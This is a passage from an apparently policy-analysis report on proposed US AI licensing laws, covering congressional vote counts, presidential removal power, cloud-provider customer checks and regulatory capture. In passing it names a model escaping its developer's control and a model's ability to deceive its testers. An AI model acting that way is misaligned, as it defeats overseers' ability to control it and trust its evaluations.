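Emergency orders are the quickest option. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028. Until then, the Secretary could act only on dangers that somebody had noticed and reported, and could not stop a secret training run that the government had never heard of. Early reports from cloud companies would therefore make the emergency powers more effective.

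Interim rules would help with those reports. Federal law lets an agency put a rule into effect before asking for comments if it has good cause, but courts read this exception narrowly, and a cloud company could argue that the agency had time to take comments first. Congress can remove most of that risk by ordering an interim rule, as it did for chemical plants. DHS's rule for those plants took effect about eight months after the law passed. At the same pace, a cloud company would have to check Fjordlight in September 2027, six months earlier than under S. 5616's own deadlines.

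With staff on loan, the office could start drafting before it had hired anyone. S. 5616 required eight named agencies, including BIS, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy, to lend at least one employee each for at least a year. Eight people could write a KYC standard, particularly with help from BIS, but they could not also review every new frontier model.

The loans could also be too short. If the eight people on loan arrived when the office opened in July 2027 and stayed only the minimum year, they would leave in July 2028. Under the bill's schedule, cloud companies would have been checking customers for only four months by then, and the office would lose the people who understood the rules best before the first fine. Two-year loans would cover the first round of enforcement.

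Congress could also name a temporary head. The 2010 law let the Treasury Secretary run parts of the CFPB until it had a director, which is how the CFPB opened on time. A similar clause in an AI bill could give the Commerce Secretary all of the Under Secretary's powers, including new powers of the kind the CFPB could not use until it had a director.

The simplest change would be to put the basic customer check in the law. S. 5616 already listed the customer's name, internet address, place of use and owners. Congress could require cloud companies to start collecting these details 90 days after enactment and let the new office add to the list later. Fjordlight would then face its first check in April 2027, three months before the office had to open. The Attorney General could sue a cloud company that ignored the law.

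## Could Congress pass a new agency, and could it stay independent?

Congress is unlikely to create an AI licensing agency before January 2029 unless President Trump agrees to one or a serious incident leads many more Republicans to support one. If Congress does create one, the president will almost certainly be able to fire its leaders, because in June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the protection against removal that traditional commissions had relied on since 1935.

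### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, 2026). They will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two independents, and probably 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Stevenson in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* The table assumes that every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

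| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 senators |
| Pass the Senate once debate ends | 51 | None |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 31 representatives and 11 senators |

Senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, and overcoming it takes 60 votes. Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority. Chuck Schumer, who kept his post as Senate Democratic leader on December 1, has refused to commit to keeping or abolishing it, according to Mesa in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle*. Abolishing it would do little for an AI agency, because Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

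Democrats could plausibly find four Republican senators to join them. Josh Hawley co-wrote both the 2023 licensing framework and the 2025 testing bill, and Jerry Moran cosponsored S. 5616, the 2024 bill with duties for cloud companies. Neither faced re-election in 2026. The House is harder, because the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer there, Celeste Maloy, and overriding a veto would take thirty more.

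Sarah Binder, a political scientist Stevenson interviewed, suggested that a bill written to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because so few senators are centrists. With a dozen, the bill would have 68 votes, just enough to override a veto in the Senate. But a bill mild enough to win those Republicans might lose Democrats who want a much tougher one.

Supporters could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, raised this option in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The annual defense bill is an obvious choice. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto within days. Lawmakers have sought to add chip export controls to this year's bill, and a duty on cloud companies to check customers would fit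 beside those controls more easily than an entire licensing agency would.

Budget bills can pass the Senate with 51 votes, but strict rules limit them to taxes and spending, so such a bill could fund an agency more easily than it could require anyone to get a license.

### Few floor votes so far

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). By Saxena's count, eleven had cleared committee by mid-September, and none had reached the House floor. The House did pass a data center bill that week, but it concerned electricity costs. It would make state regulators consider a standard for charging data centers the full cost of the new power they need.

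None of the three leading bills to create a Commerce Department regulator has had a floor vote. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Which committees would handle it?

A bill's contents determine which committees can claim it, and covering compute providers adds to the list.

| Part of the bill | House committee | Senate committee |
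|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI companies | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Model testing by CAISI | Science | Commerce |
| Customer checks run by the export control bureau, BIS | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
| A new department | Oversight | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| Lawsuits and criminal penalties | Judiciary | Judiciary |

A bill that did all five things could go to many committees, and each might delay it or remove the parts it disliked. One senator has proposed a select committee on AI, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). The House used a select committee in 2002 to combine other committees' work on the bill that created the Department of Homeland Security. A select committee on AI would help in this way only if it could write legislation as well as hold hearings.

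Democrats also plan to investigate the Commerce Department, which would house the new regulator. Hendrix and Jackson quote Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, promising to examine "corrupt abuse of power by Howard Lutnick and the Department of Commerce" in connection with the chipmaker Nvidia. Under the SAFE AI Act, Lutnick, as Commerce Secretary, could block a model's release. Some Democrats may be reluctant to vote for giving his office that power while they are subpoenaing it.

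The Nvidia investigation could still help a bill that covers compute providers. At hearings in December, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that allegedly reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang denied knowing of any diversion. Republicans who dislike the idea of licensing AI models may be more willing to make companies find out who is using their chips.

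Senate confirmation is another obstacle. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that the Senate might consider "none or close to no" Trump nominees over the next two years, though he thought negotiated appointments and bipartisan commissions might be exceptions. A bill like S. 5616, whose under secretary needs Senate confirmation, could leave its new office with nobody in charge until 2029. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would avoid this problem by letting the Commerce Secretary choose the under secretary.

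### What each side wants

Claims Journal reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules. Three days after the midterms, he offered instead to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) says the administration has a hands-off policy and expects it to strongly resist Democratic bills.

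The administration is less hands-off in practice than this suggests. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared the next month. If the MONITOR Act would mostly formalize current practice, as Hashim and colleagues think, Trump's main objection may be to making that practice compulsory, which would be a smaller disagreement than the speeches imply.

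Some Republicans in Congress want a middle course. Representative Nathaniel Moran argued in Hashim and colleagues' newsletter that the party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Testing and reporting rules could fit that approach, but a license that companies must wait for might not.

Democrats agree that Congress should do something about AI, but not that it should create a new agency. Lori Trahan wants independent experts to test leading models against safety standards. Zoe Lofgren, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants "responsible regulations for AI while also fostering innovation". Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies. Schumer has prioritized protecting consumers from the cost of powering data centers. That would be a much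 easier vote, and it could use up time Congress would need to create an AI regulator.

OpenAI has moved from supporting a licensing agency in 2023 to proposing tests by CAISI in 2026. In December its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Calling for standards doesn't commit a company to supporting a license, and critics suspect that large developers favor the rules their smaller rivals can least afford to follow.

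Cloud companies have said much less about customer checks than developers have said about model rules. Microsoft proposed licensing data centers in 2023 but was urging a hands-off approach by 2025. When the Commerce Department first asked about checks on foreign cloud customers, in 2021, many companies and trade groups warned that the checks would be expensive and could drive customers to foreign rivals. Both objections are much stronger against a rule like the one in S. 5616, which covers every foreign customer, than against a rule for the few customers who rent tens of thousands of chips.

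Safety groups set out their minimum terms in a September letter to Senate leaders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organizations asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies," to set binding safety standards. They also asked for mandatory independent testing before a company uses a model internally or releases it. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would meet the first demand, but the FRONTIER Act would not. The letter does not ask for a new agency or a license, or mention cloud companies, so these groups could support a bill that leaves out compute providers.

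Free-market critics see the veto as useful pressure. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Cato Institute), says that members of the new Congress want "heavy-handed" rules but will need something lighter to avoid a veto. This is a reasonable reading of the vote count, but it holds only if Trump would sign a light bill, and he may prefer no bill at all.

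### Why preemption became the main bargaining point

AI companies want state laws preempted, and only Congress can reliably do that. California's SB 53 already regulates frontier developers, and a company that sells one model nationwide would rather follow one set of rules than several. Supporters of federal safety rules could therefore offer to block state laws if companies and Republicans accepted audits and testing.

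In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for ten years and offered little in return. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports a different offer, made in June 2026, in which Congress would block state AI laws and pass three measures on other subjects: child safety online, digital copies of people's voices and faces, and age checks. Free speech groups objected.

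The Great American AI Act proposed a more direct trade that same month, a three-year freeze on state laws in exchange for audits of the largest developers. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The Washington Examiner called it the best chance yet for major federal action but found opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Safety groups valued the state laws it would freeze and found its federal rules too weak, while some companies found those rules too strong.

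All three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, as the safety groups asked. ARI's letter warned Congress against removing strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". But keeping those laws takes away much of what companies and Republicans stood to gain. Jay Obernolte, for one, has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Democrats can still offer to override state laws later, and they may have to if they want Trump's signature.

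A narrower trade might work for compute providers. Congress could override only state rules on customer checks and leave laws like SB 53 in place. Cloud companies would much rather run one national identity check than a different one for each state. States would give up very little, because SB 1047, California's attempt to require these checks, never took effect.

### What polls can show

A Reuters poll published in October 2026 found that most American voters think Congress and the Trump administration are not taking AI's risks seriously enough. Most also want the government to write new regulations. Claims Journal, which reported these results, did not give the sample size or question wording. A separate poll for Hashim and colleagues' publication found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown.

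People who like the idea of rules may change their minds when a poll question mentions a drawback. In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed about 3,100 adults, and about 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. This suggests that support for rules is more than a reflex, although the poll came before the incidents and elections of 2026.

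None of these results shows that voters want a licensing agency. Someone who asks for "rules" might be satisfied with published safety reports, and few people have any opinion on whether Amazon should check its customers. The polls also don't show how many people would choose a candidate based on this issue rather than the cost of living. Senators answer to their own states, and 34 of them can sustain a veto, so a bill can fail even if a large national majority supports it.

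Public concern could matter more after an accident. Mills thinks a crisis might build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate". Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, as it did when it created the Transportation Security Administration after September 11. Having a bill ready, with cloud providers' duties already written, would reduce the risk of hastily passing a bad one.

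### Who can fire the commissioners?

Congress used to make agencies independent by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms. By law, the president could remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", so a president who only disagreed with a commissioner had to wait for the term to end.

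The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner without giving a reason the law allowed. The justices reasoned that the FTC worked partly like a court and partly like a legislature, so its members did not use the president's executive power. Congress later relied on the decision when it designed many other commissions.

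In March 2025 Trump fired the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority held that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove the officials who use it.

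The vote was 6–3, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissenting justices pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on removing officials and that Congress had created independent agencies for more than a century. They also predicted chaos because the majority left so many questions open.

A president could almost certainly fire the members of an AI licensing agency, even if Congress gave it five members with long terms. The majority treated three activities as executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them and suing them in federal court. An AI agency would probably do all three. It would write safety standards, rule on license applications and go to court if Tern Labs, the invented startup, trained a model without permission.

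The known exceptions don't help much. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI commission would not have. The Court also left open whether Congress can protect judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court. Congress might be able to protect the judges on a separate court that heard appeals from developers and cloud companies, but not the agency whose decisions it reviewed.

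Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a department head would appoint the under secretary. Whether Congress could protect that official from removal is also an open question. The Court has let Congress protect some lower-ranking officials appointed this way, but they generally had limited duties and made no policy, while the under secretary would write rules for an industry.

### Independence without job protection

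Congress can still make an agency harder for one president to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote for the agency to act. The Senate can also refuse to confirm nominees.

Suppose a five-member AI commission has three members from the president's party and needs four votes to approve or block a model. The president's side would need at least one vote from the other party. If the president fired the two members from that party, the remaining three could not approve or block any model until the Senate confirmed a fourth member. Something similar happened to the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, when Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox and left the board one member short of a quorum.

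The four-vote rule protects the commission's independence only if developers need its permission to release a model. Under a law like the MONITOR Act, nobody could release an advanced model while the commission had too few members to vote, so companies would press both sides to fill the seats. Under a law like S. 5616, developers could go ahead unless the regulator objected, so a president who opposed the rules could suspend them by firing two people.

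Cloud companies would need their own rule for times when the commission could not issue licenses. If they still had to refuse unlicensed customers, every new frontier developer would lose access to compute. Congress might let existing licenses continue and allow smaller training runs, but it would have to put that in the law beforehand.

*Slaughter* weakens a main argument for a freestanding agency, because the president would control the agency whether or not it was freestanding. A separate commission could still have its own budget, public votes and members from both parties. These features make interference slower and more visible, but they also slow ordinary decisions.

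The ruling could also affect how Democrats vote. An agency created in 2027 would answer to Trump for up to two years, and he could use it to punish companies he dislikes by refusing them licenses. Justice Gorsuch noted that Congress might need a veto-proof majority to take power back from agencies it had meant to be independent. Limiting the agency's power at the start would be easier. For example, Congress could require an explanation for every refusal, give applicants a quick appeal and set the licensing power to expire after a few years unless lawmakers renewed it.

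### Why the law should name compute providers

Another Supreme Court decision makes vague laws risky for a new agency. Under a 1984 case called *Chevron*, judges usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court ended that practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. They can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still expressly leave a choice to the agency.

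Suppose Congress requires a license to "develop" a frontier model but does not mention cloud companies. The agency decides that supplying Tern with 50,000 chips counts as helping to develop one, and orders Tern's cloud company to check for a license. The cloud company sues. Before 2024 the agency might have won by showing that its reading of the law was reasonable. Now it would have to persuade the judge that its reading was the best one, and it would probably lose, because renting out chips is not what most people mean by developing a model.

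The SAFE AI Act's limit on inputs could lead to a similar dispute. If the final text named only developers, CAISI would have trouble ordering a cloud company to enforce the limit.

Technical questions the law leaves open would also end up in court, such as whether a site with 75,000 H100s met S. 5616's reporting threshold. A judge would now decide that without having to defer to the office. Congress could avoid that lawsuit by specifying the precision of the arithmetic, or by stating that the agency may choose how to measure capacity and update the method as chips improve.

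## Would the agency be captured by the companies it licenses?

An AI licensing agency would be at high risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency serves the industry it regulates rather than the public. It would license only a handful of very rich companies, whose staff would understand the technology better than the agency's staff. Cloud companies add an unusual conflict of interest, because the largest ones would report to the agency on their competitors.

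### How companies capture an agency

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic work on capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors can be worth millions of dollars to each established company while costing each customer very little, so the companies lobby hard and the customers barely notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines and had not let any new major airline start since Congress created the board in 1938.

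A license can keep out rivals even if nobody designed it to. Suppose that tests, lawyers and paperwork cost each developer $20 million a year. At two dollars per chip-hour, the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost $20 million every six hours. For Tern Labs, the invented startup, the same amount would be almost a tenth of the cost of its $216 million training run.

Companies can also influence an agency through their expertise and the jobs they offer. Officials who don't understand a new technology ask for help from people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that in AI those people mostly work for the dominant companies. An official who hopes to earn several times a federal salary at an AI company has a reason not to annoy it, and one who used to work there may share its assumptions without noticing.

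In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss argue that people often diagnose capture on weak evidence, such as a decision that the industry liked. Under Carpenter's much stricter test, a critic must explain what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry, and show that the industry set out to cause the change. For example, the FDA might approve drugs from large, established companies faster because it favors them, or because it has known them longer. Carpenter and Moss also point out that a partly captured regulator can still be better for the public than no regulator.

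*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because AI companies would try to influence it, and so would lawyers, health care companies and other groups whose income AI threatens. Those groups would presumably want stricter rules, so the agency could end up protecting them from AI rather than protecting AI companies from competition. The paper adds that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of asking for new ones, which suggests that giving the job to an existing agency would not avoid the problem.

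### Evidence from AI policy

The most direct study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four in Europe. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

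| How companies influence policy | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as steering officials toward some risks and away from others | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, such as funding researchers whose work reaches officials | 10 |
| Information management, such as choosing what officials get to see | 9 |
| Status, when officials defer to prestigious companies | 7 |
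| Media capture, such as shaping news coverage | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules or none than about strict rules that shut out rivals, which is Stigler's version of capture. One expert described companies trying to raise the compute thresholds in the European Union's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced.

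A licensing agency would be vulnerable to the same tactic, because changing one number can exempt most of an industry and few voters would notice. The July version of the FRONTIER Act made this easier than it should be by letting the under secretary raise the threshold without congressional approval.

The interviews help explain how influence works, but they can't show that it changed any particular policy. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through people they knew. The revolving door was not among the six most common answers, perhaps because the United States had almost no AI regulators in early 2024 whose staff could leave for industry.

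A newer study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, relies on news coverage instead. Birhane, Angius and colleagues counted 249 instances of what they consider capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they took these from articles published around large global AI events and sorted them into 27 patterns. The companies' most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape or harms the national interest. The count includes violations and disputed readings of privacy, copyright and labor law. Many of those would fail Carpenter's test, because a company that breaks a law has not necessarily influenced the people who write or enforce it. The study is better evidence that companies try to influence policy than that they succeed.

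### Three earlier regulators

In 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) became responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. A decade later, scientists working for the AEC estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people, but the AEC did not publish their work until 1973. When Congress split the agency in 1974, the staff who moved to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept their habits. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced some of the new agency's work.

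The Atomic Energy Commission's founding law gave it a conflict of interest, without any company having to influence it. A new AI agency could start with the same problem, because the three leading bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports, including AI.

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which the Interior Department set up in 1982, regulated the safety of offshore drilling and collected billions of dollars a year from the companies that drilled. In 2008 the department's inspector general reported that nearly a third of the staff in one MMS royalty program had accepted gifts from oil and gas companies. A 2010 report described an inspector who checked one company's platforms four times while negotiating for a job there. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded and killed 11 people, and the department soon broke up the MMS, putting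 safety, leasing and revenue in separate offices.

In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, Christopher Carrigan argues that capture explains less of the Minerals Management Service's conduct than people assumed. Politicians of both parties had wanted more drilling and more revenue for years, and the agency delivered both. Even an honest AI agency could be too lenient if its political superiors mainly wanted fast growth.

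The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was an old and respected agency when it certified Boeing's 737 MAX. Federal law let it delegate many of its checks to Boeing employees. In one internal survey, 39% of the respondents who did this work reported potential undue pressure from the company. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about that software.

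The FAA's acting head told Congress in 2019 that taking the work back would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. In 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do the checks. An AI agency would depend on companies' experts from its first day, while the FAA had decades to build its own expertise. But the AI agency would have far fewer products to check, so it might be able to afford to do the most important tests itself.

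### When the cloud company is also a rival

Google rents chips to Anthropic, owns part of it and competes with it. If Congress licensed developers and made cloud companies check their customers, Google would hold a license for its own models while keeping records on a rival's models. It might also sell computing power to the regulator, which would need a lot of it to test models. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle already share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

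Suppose Halden, an invented cloud company, trains its own frontier models and owns a tenth of Fjordlight, the invented Norwegian developer. Tern asks to use 50,000 of Halden's chips for ninety days. Before supplying them, Halden has to check Tern's license and ask what Tern plans to train.

Halden's own researchers would want the answers, which would help them estimate how large Tern's next model will be and when it will be ready. Halden could also delay Tern by three weeks by repeatedly asking for more documents. Halden would lose little if it used the chips itself in the meantime.

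With Fjordlight, Halden has the opposite incentive. If Fjordlight is worth $20 billion, Halden's share is worth $2 billion. If reporting a violation cut Fjordlight's value by 10%, Halden would lose $200 million, nearly as much as it would earn from Tern's whole order.

A good safeguard would give Halden less information and less discretion. Tern would send its training plans only to the agency, which would give Halden a license number, an expiry date and a maximum number of operations. Halden's compliance staff would check Tern's identity and count the compute it used. If they had not approved or refused the order within ten working days, the agency would decide. The law would forbid the compliance staff to share Tern's file with Halden's researchers. American phone companies already follow a similar rule, under which a carrier that gets confidential information from another carrier to provide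 a service may use it only for that service, and not for its own marketing.

The agency would also compare how quickly Halden approved rivals and Fjordlight, and how often it reported each. An outside auditor would have to count the compute that Halden's own researchers used. The agency could run its own tests on the Energy Department's supercomputers so that it would not have to store evidence about Halden's rivals on Halden's machines.

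Even then, Halden's sales team would know the size and length of Tern's order, and its engineers could see how much power the chips used. Jayapal's plan to separate AI infrastructure from AI systems would go further, but it would require breaking up some of the largest companies in the country.

### The charge against licensing

When Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, critics accused OpenAI of trying to lock out competitors. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), compared executives who seek regulation to block competitors to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition while sincere campaigners made it respectable. After Anthropic warned in 2025 about a cyberattack that used AI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge against the company, telling a senator, "You're being played by people who want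 regulatory capture" (Fortune, 2025).

Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of several corporate accusations of capture from 2023, including some from Andreessen and LeCun. Both men's companies also had interests at stake. Andreessen's firm invests in AI startups. Meta, where LeCun worked at the time, published models that anyone could download, and licensing might have restricted such releases.

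Altman answered that small companies should face lighter rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a similar critic on social media that it is a "false choice" to assume that regulation concentrates power and leaving AI alone spreads it. Both replies are reasonable but general. Whether a license protects incumbents depends on who has to get one and what it costs. OpenAI's later behavior is mixed evidence. By 2025 Altman opposed mandatory approval before release, which is odd if he had wanted it as a barrier to rivals, although he may have decided that having no license was even better.

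### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill drew accusations of capture from opposing sides.

Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill was too weak. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

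*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would not defer to Commerce or to outside evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

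Under the draft, developers could choose and pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also blocked many state AI laws, so a developer could have escaped a strict state rule without facing a strict federal one. But Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, such as the draft's rules on companies' security.

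Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the basic idea, saying the draft contained "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the harm thresholds came from California law and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. He compared the court process to the one for urgent workplace dangers and promised to revise the preemption wording.

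Mowshowitz, who writes the blog cited in this report as thezvi, answered that a judge can halt a workplace danger before hearing from the company. He wanted the government to be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue about it afterward. Anthropic's fear of abuse is understandable, since the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk during a dispute over how the military could use its models. But the government could issue an emergency order without waiting for permission, and a court could review it within days.

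David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to President Trump, warned that the draft, which classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A training run at that threshold costs only about $14 million.

Revenue and spending thresholds can address much of this objection. Anthropic's June framework, which the draft was meant to turn into law, covered only developers that also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Tern would be exempt under those thresholds, but Sacks would have a good point if the law left them out.

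The draft is evidence that Anthropic tried to shape the law, which is normal lobbying. It would be evidence of capture only if Congress adopted the weak parts because Anthropic wanted them. The leak was a safeguard because it let critics read the text before any lawmaker had introduced it. In December, Amodei admitted that the preemption clause had been too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as if it were a complete bill, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026).

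### Amodei's November plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a stricter law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block training or releases.

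Sacks called this "regulatory capture". He argued that large laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The $20 million example supports Sacks's argument about fixed costs, and a poorly written law could well cover custom models, as the fine-tuning rule in the July version of the FRONTIER Act might have done. Congress could fix this by counting only each company's own spending. VandeHei and Allen note a problem with broad exemptions, since small models can also be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

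Other parts of the plan look less like an attempt at capture. Amodei wants federal law to be mostly a minimum that states can exceed, and wants careless companies to remain liable for harm even if they followed the rules. A company looking for protection would normally want federal law to stop states from going further, and compliance to shield it from liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both of Amodei's proposals, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards far too low.

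Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). That would avoid creating an agency that could be captured. But liability applies only after somebody gets hurt, and a company could not pay for the worst accidents that licensing is meant to prevent. Amodei wants both liability and regulation.

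A slower pace could help or hurt Anthropic. A waiting period gives rivals time to catch up with the leading company, but if it applies to everyone, the leader may keep its place. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei first called for a slowdown. Karpf's doubt about letting the industry police itself holds even if Amodei is completely sincere, and is a reason to have someone outside the industry write the rules.

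### Which safeguards would help?

Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, non-industry funding for AI research, and better access to policymaking for outside groups. These would help any regulator, but a law creating an AI agency could be more specific.

Federal law already stops senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year, but they can immediately start work at a company it regulates. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposed stronger conflict-of-interest rules. A ban on hiring anyone from an AI company would be a mistake, because few other people have trained a frontier model. The agency could instead make new staff sell their shares and stay out of cases about their old employers. Officials who decide on licenses could be required to spend a year away from the industry, with pay, after they leave. If ten left each year and each received $400,000,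 this would cost $4 million a year.

Charging the industry fees would protect the agency from budget cuts by Congress, but it can make an agency afraid of losing customers. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a bank regulator, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from Washington Mutual, and banks could switch to another regulator by changing their charters. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office two years later. Industry funding works for FINRA, which oversees brokers, partly because brokers cannot easily leave. With only five main license holders, an AI agency could depend even more on each one. The law should set the fees by formula, perhaps based on compute use, and they should be the same whether the agency approves or refuses a model.

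The agency could publish its meetings with companies, its reasons for each decision and any change to a compute threshold. Journalists and rival companies could then spot favoritism. The agency would have to keep customers' compute use secret for a time, but it could publish each cloud company's average approval time for rivals and for developers the company partly owns.

**Independent auditors.** Letting a developer choose its auditor risks the problem that Bullock described. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely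 report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

Pollution is much easier to measure than a model's ability to deceive its testers, and there may be too few qualified AI auditors to assign at random. Cloud companies would be a better place to start, because a second auditor can recount chip-hours from the same billing records.

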